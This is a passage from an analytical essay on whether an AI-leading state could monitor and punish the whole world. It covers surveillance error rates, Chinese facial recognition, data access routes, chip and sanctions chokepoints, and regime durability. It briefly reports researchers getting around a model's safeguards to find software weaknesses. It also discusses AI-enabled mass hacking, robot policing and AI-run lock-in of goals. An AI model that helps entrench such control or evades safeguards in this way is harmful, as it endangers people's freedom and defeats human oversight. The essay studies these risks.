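Different kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent. A police officer can visit the suspect, search the house or talk to the neighbours. This takes many officers, especially if the first test runs daily. If the test flagged eight million more innocent people each day and each officer could check eight of them a day, the state would need a million officers. A government can at least send officers within its own borders, but abroad it would have to ask the local police, send its own agents, or re-examine the same recordings.

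The monitoring state might not know its error rates. To measure them, it has to find out which suspects were innocent, and a repressive legal system can make that very hard. Ryan and colleagues report that China acquitted 418 people in 2024, for a conviction rate of 99.7%. A developer who used those verdicts to check a policing system would learn almost nothing about its mistakes. Real targets also try to avoid attention, so a model might catch 99% of the plotters in old recordings but far fewer of those who know they are being monitored.

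### What AI surveillance has done so far

The strongest statistical evidence that AI helps a government control people comes from a study of facial recognition in China by Beraja and colleagues. They combined 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In some 28,000 of these contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They found that local agencies bought more of this AI in the three months after unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less police AI would therefore be misleading, because the places with the most were often those where people had already been protesting.

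The economists used the weather to get around this problem. Rain, thunder and wind affect how likely people are to protest on a given day, especially when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country. The economists used 18 weather measurements and reports of unrest in other places to predict how much unrest to expect in each prefecture. They then checked whether conditions that favored unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more AI.

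Increasing a prefecture's stock of police AI by one standard deviation, a fairly large amount, cut the effect of unrest-prone weather by a quarter. An increase of the same relative size in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. These results fit the idea that interpreting images used to be the bottleneck, because cameras collected images either way but reduced unrest only when paired with software that could recognise faces.

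Unlike the weather, AI purchases are up to the police, so another difference between prefectures might explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues tested several such differences, including past unrest and local officials' career incentives, and none explained it. The estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The economists also caution that they do not regard AI as the main source of China's political stability.

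Their data end before language models came into wide use. Ryan and colleagues describe how Chinese cities and police forces have started to adopt these models. Shanghai's Pudong district has a "City Brain" that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste disposal, and in 2021 Western media reported that it had access to at least 290,000 cameras. A contract for a similar system in one town within the district required software that could detect crowds and raise an alarm. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek's R1 model to its own City Brain, and many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. A bureau in Gansu province said its new platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles.

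Announcements like these are weak evidence of what the systems can do. Ryan and colleagues judge that cities are still at a fairly early stage of using generative AI for surveillance. They also think combining and analysing data from different departments is at least as hard as collecting it. Even a government that owns all the cameras can have trouble getting its agencies to work together, and a foreign state would have to combine data from many countries whose agencies use different formats and languages.

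AI already does much of the work of censorship, scanning huge amounts of material, and can delete a banned post within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements and found that Chinese companies were still hiring human reviewers. The companies wanted people with "political acumen" who could recognise when a story might become sensitive, and typically offered between $420 and $840 a month. Reviewers also report the software's mistakes for engineers to fix, so companies may need fewer of them in future. CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), a March interview with Ryan, describes China as using AI at scale to censor and monitor its people while exporting the tools.

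These domestic results are a poor guide to what a state could do abroad. In 2022, people across China protested against strict Covid lockdowns. Some covered their faces and never spoke to the police, yet officers still identified them and came to their homes to warn them. Facial recognition, phone tracking and biometric databases helped the police find people, but it took a visit to show them that protesting was dangerous. Chinese law also requires internet companies to monitor their users. A foreign government has no officers to send and cannot give those companies orders. The weather study measures unrest on streets that the Chinese police already control, so it cannot show how well the same software would work without those police.

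The closest thing to global monitoring in the Chinese evidence concerns ethnic minorities. Ryan and colleagues found that the state is developing language models to monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers, so the government is paying for the work. It also wants to use the technology on speakers who live abroad. This is good evidence that China wants to watch some people in other countries, but not that it wants to watch everyone. It also suggests that interpretation will cost more in some languages than in others, because thousands have even less text to train on.

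### Selling surveillance to other governments

Selling to the police at home seems to have helped Chinese companies sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that winning a police contract after local unrest tripled the likelihood that a company would start exporting. In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) counted international sales of facial-recognition technology between 2008 and 2021. They started from the references in an earlier report on AI surveillance, used software to search company websites and news stories for more sales, and had people check the results.

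Of the 1,636 deals identified, Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215. China sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, and the United States sold to 57. Compared with its other high-tech exports, China's surveillance AI went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, which also bought more of it in years of unrest. Mature democracies did not buy more in such years, and American surveillance exports did not go disproportionately to either autocracies or democracies.

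The economists conclude that China may be exporting its surveillance state through trade. But their data show only who sold to whom, not whether the seller can see the pictures, as it would need to for global monitoring. The study also relies on what companies and journalists chose to announce, and it includes prices for only about 5% of the deals, so it is hard to tell large sales from small ones.

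One of the cases that prompted the study was a *Wall Street Journal* report that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped governments in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei rejected the report. If the report was accurate, the technicians had the kind of access that could let a supplier copy data for its own government. But in this case, it was the African governments that chose the targets and benefited from the spying.

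An older case shows that a seller can spy on its customers. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made encryption machines. They rigged the machines and read the messages of many governments that bought them. The operation lasted for decades, but the Soviet Union and China never bought from the company. A state that fears foreign spying has good reason to avoid foreign equipment, so this method may work worst against the countries that the leading state most wants to watch.

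### Ways into another country's data

Cloud services may be the easiest way for a government to watch people abroad. If people in one country store their messages and documents with a company in another, the second country's government can order the company to hand them over. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency collected foreigners' communications from major American internet companies. AI services could widen this access considerably. If foreign officials and engineers use an American or Chinese model to write reports and fix software, the company that runs the model receives the plans they enter into it.

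Phones offer even more, because billions of people already carry one with a camera, a microphone and a location sensor. Bostrom counts them among the forerunners of his freedom tag. A state that could make a phone company add spying software to an ordinary update would not have to persuade anyone to wear a tag. AI would also make the spying harder to notice. Uploading a day's video at one megabit per second would use about seven gigabytes, which would drain the battery and show up in the phone's data use. If the phone transcribed speech itself, it could send a day's conversation of 16,000 words in about 100 kilobytes, less than a single photograph.

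A state can also tap the undersea cables that carry most internet traffic between continents. This reveals much about who communicates with whom, but may miss traffic that stays within a country. A state can watch another country by satellite without its permission, and Ryan and colleagues describe AI-enabled satellites that China directs at Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. But satellites cannot pick up conversations or show what somebody is typing indoors.

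Satellites are more useful for finding rival AI projects. Training a frontier model requires large data centres that use a lot of electricity and cooling, so a state could begin by watching a few thousand buildings instead of eight billion people. It would still have to find out what the computers inside were doing, and a very efficient project might fit in an ordinary-looking building. Even so, a state that only wanted to keep its lead could get much of what it needed with far less surveillance than Bostrom describes.

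The remaining method is to break into another country's systems. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of several US telephone companies. Among other things, they copied information the companies had collected for American police under court orders. This suggests that a government's surveillance makes its people easier for foreigners to watch. Anyone who broke into a system like Pudong's might gain access to hundreds of thousands of cameras at once, and to the software that already combined their data.

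AI could make the most difference here. A state has a limited number of skilled hackers, so today it has to choose its targets. With millions of capable AI hackers, it might try to break into every phone company, ministry and camera network in the world, and then use more AI to read what they stole. As with the theft of AI models, success would depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A country slightly behind the leader would also have AI to search its own systems for weaknesses, but poorer countries might depend on the leader for their defences too.

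Encryption protects much of the data that passes through cables and cloud services. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decode a message, so the company that carries it cannot read it even if ordered to. This does not help if the phone is compromised. Bostrom makes the same point about his panopticon, where the authorities do not need to break codes because they can see what people type and what appears on their screens. A state that wants to read encrypted messages therefore has to break into individual devices, which is slower and riskier than copying everything from one cable.

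A state would also struggle to collect data from networks that other countries control. Many of the messages that people in China send go through Tencent, which answers to Beijing and already helps to monitor its users, so an American government could not get them by ordering an American company to hand them over. Countries can also require companies to store data locally, build their own phones and cameras, and keep their most sensitive computers off the internet. These measures cost money, and most countries could not replace every foreign product. The large powers can go furthest, so a state that tried to watch the world would probably see small, dependent countries well and its main rivals badly.

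The monitoring would also become harder to hide as it grew. A state can spy on a few thousand foreigners for years without anyone noticing, but engineers anywhere could discover monitoring software on a billion phones. Once they did, governments would start to replace the leader's products, and the leader would lose some of its access. It could avoid this only if other countries had no alternative to its products or were too afraid to switch.

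A sufficiently dominant state might stop hiding its surveillance and order other governments to collect the data. Those governments already have police and telephone companies, and many have cameras that can recognise faces. The dominant state would supply the AI and demand a copy of the data, which would avoid most of the technical obstacles. But the monitoring would then depend on whether that state could make refusing worse than obeying, because a government that could safely refuse would have good reason to.

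## How the leading state could punish what it sees

The fourth premise requires the leading state to have penalties that it could use routinely. War is poorly suited to enforcing everyday rules, and against a nuclear power it may be suicidal. Sanctions are penalties short of war, such as cutting off money, trade, chips or AI services, and a state with a large lead in AI would have some new ones.

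A state can cut another country off to coerce its government into changing its conduct, which works only if that government gives in. It can also do so to deny the government the means to do something, which can work whatever the government decides. Enforcing a ban on rival AI projects mainly requires denial, but making foreigners obey rules about anything else requires coercion.

### Hubs and chokepoints

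The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call it "weaponized interdependence" when a state turns a network that everyone relies on against some of its users. Many global networks have a few hubs that handle most of the traffic. Businesses create these hubs because a central intermediary is cheaper than thousands of separate links and newcomers prefer to join the network that most others already use. Leaving is hard because a competing network is of little use until many users move to it together.

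A government with power over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries the messages banks send each other to arrange payments. By 2016, SWIFT served about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

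SWIFT did not want to help governments watch its users, and in 1992 it refused to give its records to an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, arguing that it was like a telephone company. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury decided it could legally demand the records. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, which made the demand hard to resist, and the Treasury secretly used the data for years to trace terrorists' money.

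In 2012, the United States and the European Union used SWIFT as a chokepoint against Iran. A US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself, and the EU then banned it from serving listed Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's main aims in the talks that produced the 2015 agreement to limit its nuclear programme. When the United States left that agreement in 2018 and threatened to cut Iran off again, SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks despite the EU's objections.

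Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs both jurisdiction over a hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. The United States had jurisdiction over the big internet companies and used it to collect data. But it had committed to keeping online business largely free of government control, so it had few ways to make those companies cut foreigners off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the benefit of controlling a hub as a bargaining advantage, which is less than the power to command.

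### Chips as a chokepoint

The supply of AI chips also depends on a few hubs. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Only Nvidia is American, so the United States needs its allies to cooperate, or has to force them to. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the Match Act, a bill that would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in December to include it in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. ASML expects to earn about 20% of this year's revenue in China, so the Netherlands has a good deal to lose by complying.

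In November 2026, the US Commerce Department extended its controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide computing power above a set limit to companies based in China or about 20 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the government presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

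The American rules on remote access to chips combine the panopticon and chokepoint effects. Foreign data centres must find out who owns their customers and give suppliers enough information, or they may lose access to American chips. The rules can also apply to chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre needs authorisation if it later starts providing the restricted access. The Commerce Department has also threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting. But the required checks cover who rents the machines and reveal little about what the machines are doing.

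Another measure in the defence package, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to tell where exported chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves as possible methods. Signals are the hardest to evade. In one version, a chip answers a coded message from a server whose location is known, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler cannot speed up the answer, so a chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Singapore unless someone extracted its secret key.

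The American semiconductor industry's trade association has called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The bill would only help the government locate chips, but Foster plans another that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before going online. A government that issued such licences might be able to disable chips it had already allowed companies to export.

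These measures would come too late for chips already in China without such features. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, most likely 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would provide nearly 190 times the new limit on rented compute. Nvidia, which has an interest in looser controls, says the known smuggling is tiny compared with what China already has. American prosecutors are investigating whether one of Nvidia's customers, the Singapore company Megaspeed, smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the export laws.

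Denying a country chips is also a slow punishment. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that got no new chips would see its share of the total fall to a quarter of its original level after one year and a sixteenth after two. It would eventually fall far behind, but in the meantime it could finish any project that needed only its existing chips. A country that made its own chips would fall behind more slowly.

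### The order of June 2026

A company can stop providing an AI service almost immediately. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

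In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this exposed nothing special, because several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (reported by S&P Global, 2026).

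The order may have exceeded the department's powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who prompts a model never receives its weights or code, so it is doubtful that the company has exported anything. One company sued over the order on 23 June, but the dispute ended before a court could settle the question. On 26 June, the government allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time.

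The order shows how easily the United States could punish another country, though it was not doing so here, because it demanded nothing from any foreign government. Farrell and Newman had found that the American government lacked the means to make internet companies cut foreigners off. In this case, it forced a cutoff with one letter, without the review by other departments that a licence application normally gets. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has tools to limit the spread of their models.

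The order was also very poorly targeted. It cut off Americans and allies but officially took nothing from people in China, where Anthropic did not offer its models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's customers could still use its older models or switch to another company's. A chokepoint works only if the alternatives are much worse. Many Chinese models can be downloaded, and nobody can withdraw the copies people already have. If the leader's AI were years ahead and foreign banks, hospitals and power companies depended on it, a similar order could do enormous harm.

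### A ban on rival AI

In the strongest version of the scenario, the leading state forbids everyone else from building advanced AI, detects violations and penalises them automatically. If it could enforce this rule, no other country could develop the AI it might need to resist later rules.

Aschenbrenner proposes a milder arrangement in *Situational Awareness*. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to gain a healthy lead of perhaps two years. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China and other adversaries a deal. The adversaries would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return, they would get its peaceful benefits and a promise that the winners would not interfere in their affairs. He models the deal on nuclear nonproliferation, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear technology and American military power ultimately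 enforced the rules.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty between equals could work before then. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by secretly building more. If a lead of months in AI is decisive, a country that secretly breaks a treaty could win everything. But this reasoning also makes his own deal less attractive to China, which would have to rely on a promise from a country that could break it without fear. He writes that anyone with superintelligence will find it hard to resist crushing opposition.

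If China refused the deal or cheated on it, the United States would have to find the violation, work out who was responsible, choose a penalty and impose it in time. AI could help with all of this. It could compare satellite images, electricity use, chip sales and location signals to find discrepancies. Small projects might still escape notice, because 750 H100s, with cooling and other equipment, use perhaps a megawatt, about as much as a large office building. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's view that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

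The leader would also have to establish who was behind a project. Smugglers hide behind chains of companies, but AI might trace owners, payments and shipments in hours instead of months. A rival could mislead the AI by planting evidence that pointed to the wrong country. Unless the leader could act alone, it would also have to persuade other governments that its evidence was sound. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, which it did not. They had failed to persuade France and Germany.

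Sanctions on a whole country often hurt ordinary people more than the officials responsible. With enough data, AI could identify the engineers, suppliers and officials involved in a forbidden project, and the leading state could freeze their accounts and withdraw their AI services while leaving their neighbours alone. Allies would have less reason to object to these narrower penalties because they would suffer less harm from them. Narrower penalties would also make it practical to punish much smaller offences. No state would impose a trade embargo because one foreign journalist had criticised it, but the leading state could close that journalist's accounts with little effort or disruption to trade.

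Penalties could take effect within minutes if chips needed a valid licence to run. Speed would matter in an intelligence explosion, when a rival might catch up during the months that sanctions take to work. Threats might also be more believable, because a rival could not hope that the leader would back down. But mistaken penalties would take effect just as quickly. A system that checked 10,000 data centres every day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would shut down about one innocent data centre a day, and some of these would serve hospitals and banks in friendly countries. Allies would probably insist that a person check each case first, which would bring back much of the delay.

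Automatic penalties also work only if the target uses something the leader controls. If a Chinese data centre runs Chinese models on Chinese chips, the United States has nothing to switch off. It could still threaten China's trade or try to hack the data centre. Bombing the data centre would mean attacking a nuclear power, which would be safe only if AI had already made the United States militarily dominant.

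### How often sanctions work

The best-known study of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues. Its third edition, from 2007, covers 204 episodes beginning with the First World War. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. By this standard, sanctions succeeded 34% of the time. The success rate was about half when the goal was a modest policy change, but only around 30% when the goal was to change the target's government or weaken its military.

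In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape put the success rate much lower, at about 4%. He examined an earlier edition, in which Hufbauer and colleagues had counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of them. He concluded that 18 of the others had been decided by force, eight had failed to make the target give in, six were not really economic sanctions, and three were unclear.

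Pape tested whether sanctions work without force, while Hufbauer and colleagues credited sanctions that contributed to a success. The Hufbauer figure is a better guide to what the leading state could do to a weak country, which it could also threaten with invasion. Pape's figure applies better to a leading state facing a nuclear power that it does not dare attack. Both figures probably understate the value of threats, because a country that gives in early may never be sanctioned and so may not appear in the data.

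Iran's experience suggests that the success of economic punishment depends heavily on other countries. The sanctions that the United States and Europe imposed together in 2012 helped bring Iran to an agreement three years later. After 2018, the United States again badly damaged Iran's economy, this time over European objections, and Iran responded by enriching uranium well beyond the limits it had accepted. In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. A chokepoint let the United States hurt Iran both times, but did not give it control over Iran's government.

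Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so a state that could use them may decide not to. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the China region in the three months to October 2026, and that the company successfully lobbied against an earlier bill to restrict its sales. China can also cut off supplies that the United States needs. In 2025, it tightened controls on exports of rare-earth metals, which American manufacturers need for magnets, and the two governments then agreed to suspend several restrictions on each other. According to S&P Global, the US export-control bureau added nobody to its blacklist between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008. A leading state that could make everything it needed would have less to fear from retaliation, but the United States is far from that today.

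### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it tried to prevent other countries from building them. In June 1946, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect countries for secret projects. Violators would face "condign punishment", and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was in place.

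The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and would not give up the veto. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union continued its own project with the help of stolen American designs and tested a bomb in August 1949.

Some people thought the United States should have used its nuclear monopoly more forcefully. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. But few Americans wanted another world war, and the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, which would have taken days to assemble. It had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response.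 American planners knew little about where Soviet nuclear sites were, and they thought they had more time. In July 1949, the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely year for the first Soviet bomb.

The American nuclear monopoly was not much use in smaller disputes either. In 1948, the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, although only the United States had the bomb. A threat to destroy Moscow over access to the city would have been hard to believe. The United States and Britain instead supplied the city by air for nearly a year.

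The nonproliferation regime that Aschenbrenner admires came much later. The United States negotiated its central treaty with the Soviet Union, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968, when five countries had nuclear weapons. It probably helped to keep the number of nuclear powers low, but North Korea joined it, left it and built a bomb despite severe sanctions. The precedent therefore supports more strongly an arrangement that the strongest rivals both want than one that a single winner imposes.

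AI might remove some of the limits that the United States faced in the 1940s. A leader with enough compute could run millions of copies of its best systems, so it would not face a shortage like the United States did with its 13 unassembled bombs. Better surveillance might have revealed the Soviet project years before the test. AI would also let a state make threats much smaller than a nuclear attack. It could cut off one laboratory, then the company that owned it, then the banks that financed the company. A rival would find each of these threats more believable than a threat to destroy its capital. If robots and AI hackers did the fighting, tired soldiers and reluctant voters would be less of an obstacle.

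AI might reduce the number of people who had to agree before a government tried to rule the world, but it would not by itself make a government want to. The leading state would also need its advantage to last long enough to use. The United States had four years without a nuclear rival and still did not have time to build a large arsenal, and its present lead in AI is about seven months. An intelligence explosion could make those months much more valuable. But the leading state's main rivals can already strike its cities with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do to the United States during the American nuclear monopoly.

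## Whether such a regime would last

The fifth premise is that the leading state would keep its power over other countries. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so the closest evidence comes from repressive governments within single countries. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. A regime in this data set ends when the basic rules about who can lead change, so one regime can have several rulers. About 45% of changes of ruler also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended were replaced by another autocracy. When Iranians overthrew the Shah in 1979, for example, Muslim clerics set up a new autocracy.

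A repressive regime can fall without the repression ending. If rebels overthrew the rulers of a state with a global surveillance system, they would inherit the system and might keep using it. A regime can also survive but become much milder, as has often happened when a new leader took over.

### Succession

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he points out that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition as dictator and fell only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. After their deaths, Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives. Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up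 in 1991. In Caplan's view, totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

Most dictatorships, however, seem to survive the ruler's death in office. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the ruler left in any other way, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Coups occurred in the same year as the death in 6% of cases, compared with 32% for other exits, the researchers report in Good Authority. Part of the difference arises because coups and civil wars happen to regimes that are already in trouble, while rulers who die in office were usually secure.

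These findings are compatible with Caplan's argument, because a regime that survives its ruler's death, as most do, can still soften. The Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, so both cases count as survival, even though life under each regime changed enormously.

AI might help a regime choose successors who would not soften it. Caplan thinks the real danger to totalitarian rule comes from secret sceptics within the party, and in 2008 he suggested that brain scans or genetic tests might expose them. An AI that had read every message a candidate ever sent might also expose them. But people also change their minds after they take power, so even a perfect record of Gorbachev's opinions at 40 might not have shown what he would do at 55. Caplan also thinks that Stalin and Mao might still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. Life extension of that kind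 would make successions rare, but the ruler could still change his own mind.

### Coups, revolts and disobedient soldiers

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, examined how dictators who had ruled for at least 20 years left office after the Cold War. Of these dictators, 31% died in office, revolts removed 24%, and coups removed 10%. The longer a dictator rules, the less likely his own circle is to remove him, because he has had time to get rid of rivals. Divisions among the elite still matter in revolts, because visible quarrels at the top encourage people to protest and the outcome often depends on whether the security forces protect the ruler.

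Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to act against their fellow citizens. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces let them pass. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and seized power, but an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Past rulers have needed thousands of armed people to obey orders to suppress opposition. If AI controlled the drones and robots that did the policing, the ruler would need only a few people to maintain them, and perhaps eventually none.

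A ruler could benefit from replacing only some soldiers with robots. Even a small force of obedient robots could guard the capital, and AI could monitor the human officers for signs of a plot. Plotters have to find each other and agree on a plan, and each conversation would give the regime a chance to catch them. But human armies also have an advantage, because soldiers in different units make their own decisions and a mutiny may not spread. If thousands of robots ran the same model, one flaw or one stolen password could turn all of them against the ruler at once.

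Revolts need coordination, and someone who hates the government may stay at home because he does not know how many of his neighbours agree. Once a crowd forms, he can see that he is not alone. A regime that detected dissent early could arrest or bribe the first few organisers before anyone else heard of them. The study of facial recognition and unrest in China suggests that this is at least partly possible.

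Caplan nevertheless thinks better surveillance is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin's death, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without needing a camera in every home. His argument is persuasive for regimes as thorough as the Soviet one. But most dictatorships are less thorough, and surveillance would probably help those that would otherwise fall to a revolt.

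### Poverty and the outside world

Caplan argues that the history of communism is evidence against the idea that economic failure brings down repressive regimes. Communist rule was very secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Being poorer than freer countries did more to weaken communist rule, because senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system.

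Workers can also threaten a government by refusing to work. In 1980, strikes in Poland forced the Communist government to recognise Solidarity, an independent trade union. If AI and robots did most of the work, a strike would do the government little harm, and it could feed everyone without giving them any power. It would also have less reason to allow the free discussion and private business that human innovation tends to need.

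A regime can protect its officials from foreign influence by cutting off contact with the outside world. Caplan calls this the hermit strategy and gives North Korea and Communist Albania as examples. But a closed country learns little from others and falls behind, and it may eventually become weak enough for foreigners to overthrow at little risk. Japan's shoguns restricted foreign contact from the 1630s and kept power for more than two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate fell 15 years later.

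A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. It would have no foreign army to fear, and its officials would have no freer country to compare it with. It could stop all progress without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might make it more stable, because a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. If a few totalitarian states shared the world, as in Orwell's *1984*, they would have some of the same protection, since each would look as miserable as the others. That protection would weaken if a region broke away and became freer.

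This argument applies only to a state that has absorbed or controls every other country. A state that could read foreigners' messages and close their bank accounts, but could not conquer China or Russia, would still face rivals that could offer an example of a different life, shelter its opponents, and build up their strength. Caplan's worst case therefore requires the strongest version of the second premise, in which AI makes even nuclear powers unable to resist.

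### Goals that do not drift

A world government with no foreign enemies would still have to prevent its own officials from gradually changing its aims. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could solve this problem. They claim that people could use AGI to store a detailed account of their values indefinitely without losing any of it, and could build institutions run by AGI that would competently pursue those values until something outside stopped them. They also claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

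The first claim depends on digital copying. Suppose a regime stores its goals in several places, regularly compares the copies, and replaces any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of an error between checks, and the errors are independent, the chance that most of three copies are wrong at any given check is about three in a million. With seven copies, it is about one in 30 billion.

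People can come to read a stored text very differently, as American judges have done with the Constitution over two centuries. A regime could guard against this by storing a whole AI system along with the text. When a new question came up, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask what the founders would have wanted. It could also reset the AI systems that carried out its orders before long experience changed their goals. Human institutions cannot do this, because their founders die and each generation has to teach the next.

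If the AI misunderstood the ruler from the start, every copy would share the mistake, so comparing copies would not reveal it. The argument also shows only that such an institution is technically possible, and leaves open whether anyone would build one. In 2021, the writer Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it linked to informal notes by Riedel. The later paper makes the technical case much more carefully, but the case can't be tested against a real example because no institution has lasted a million years.

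### Who the AI would obey

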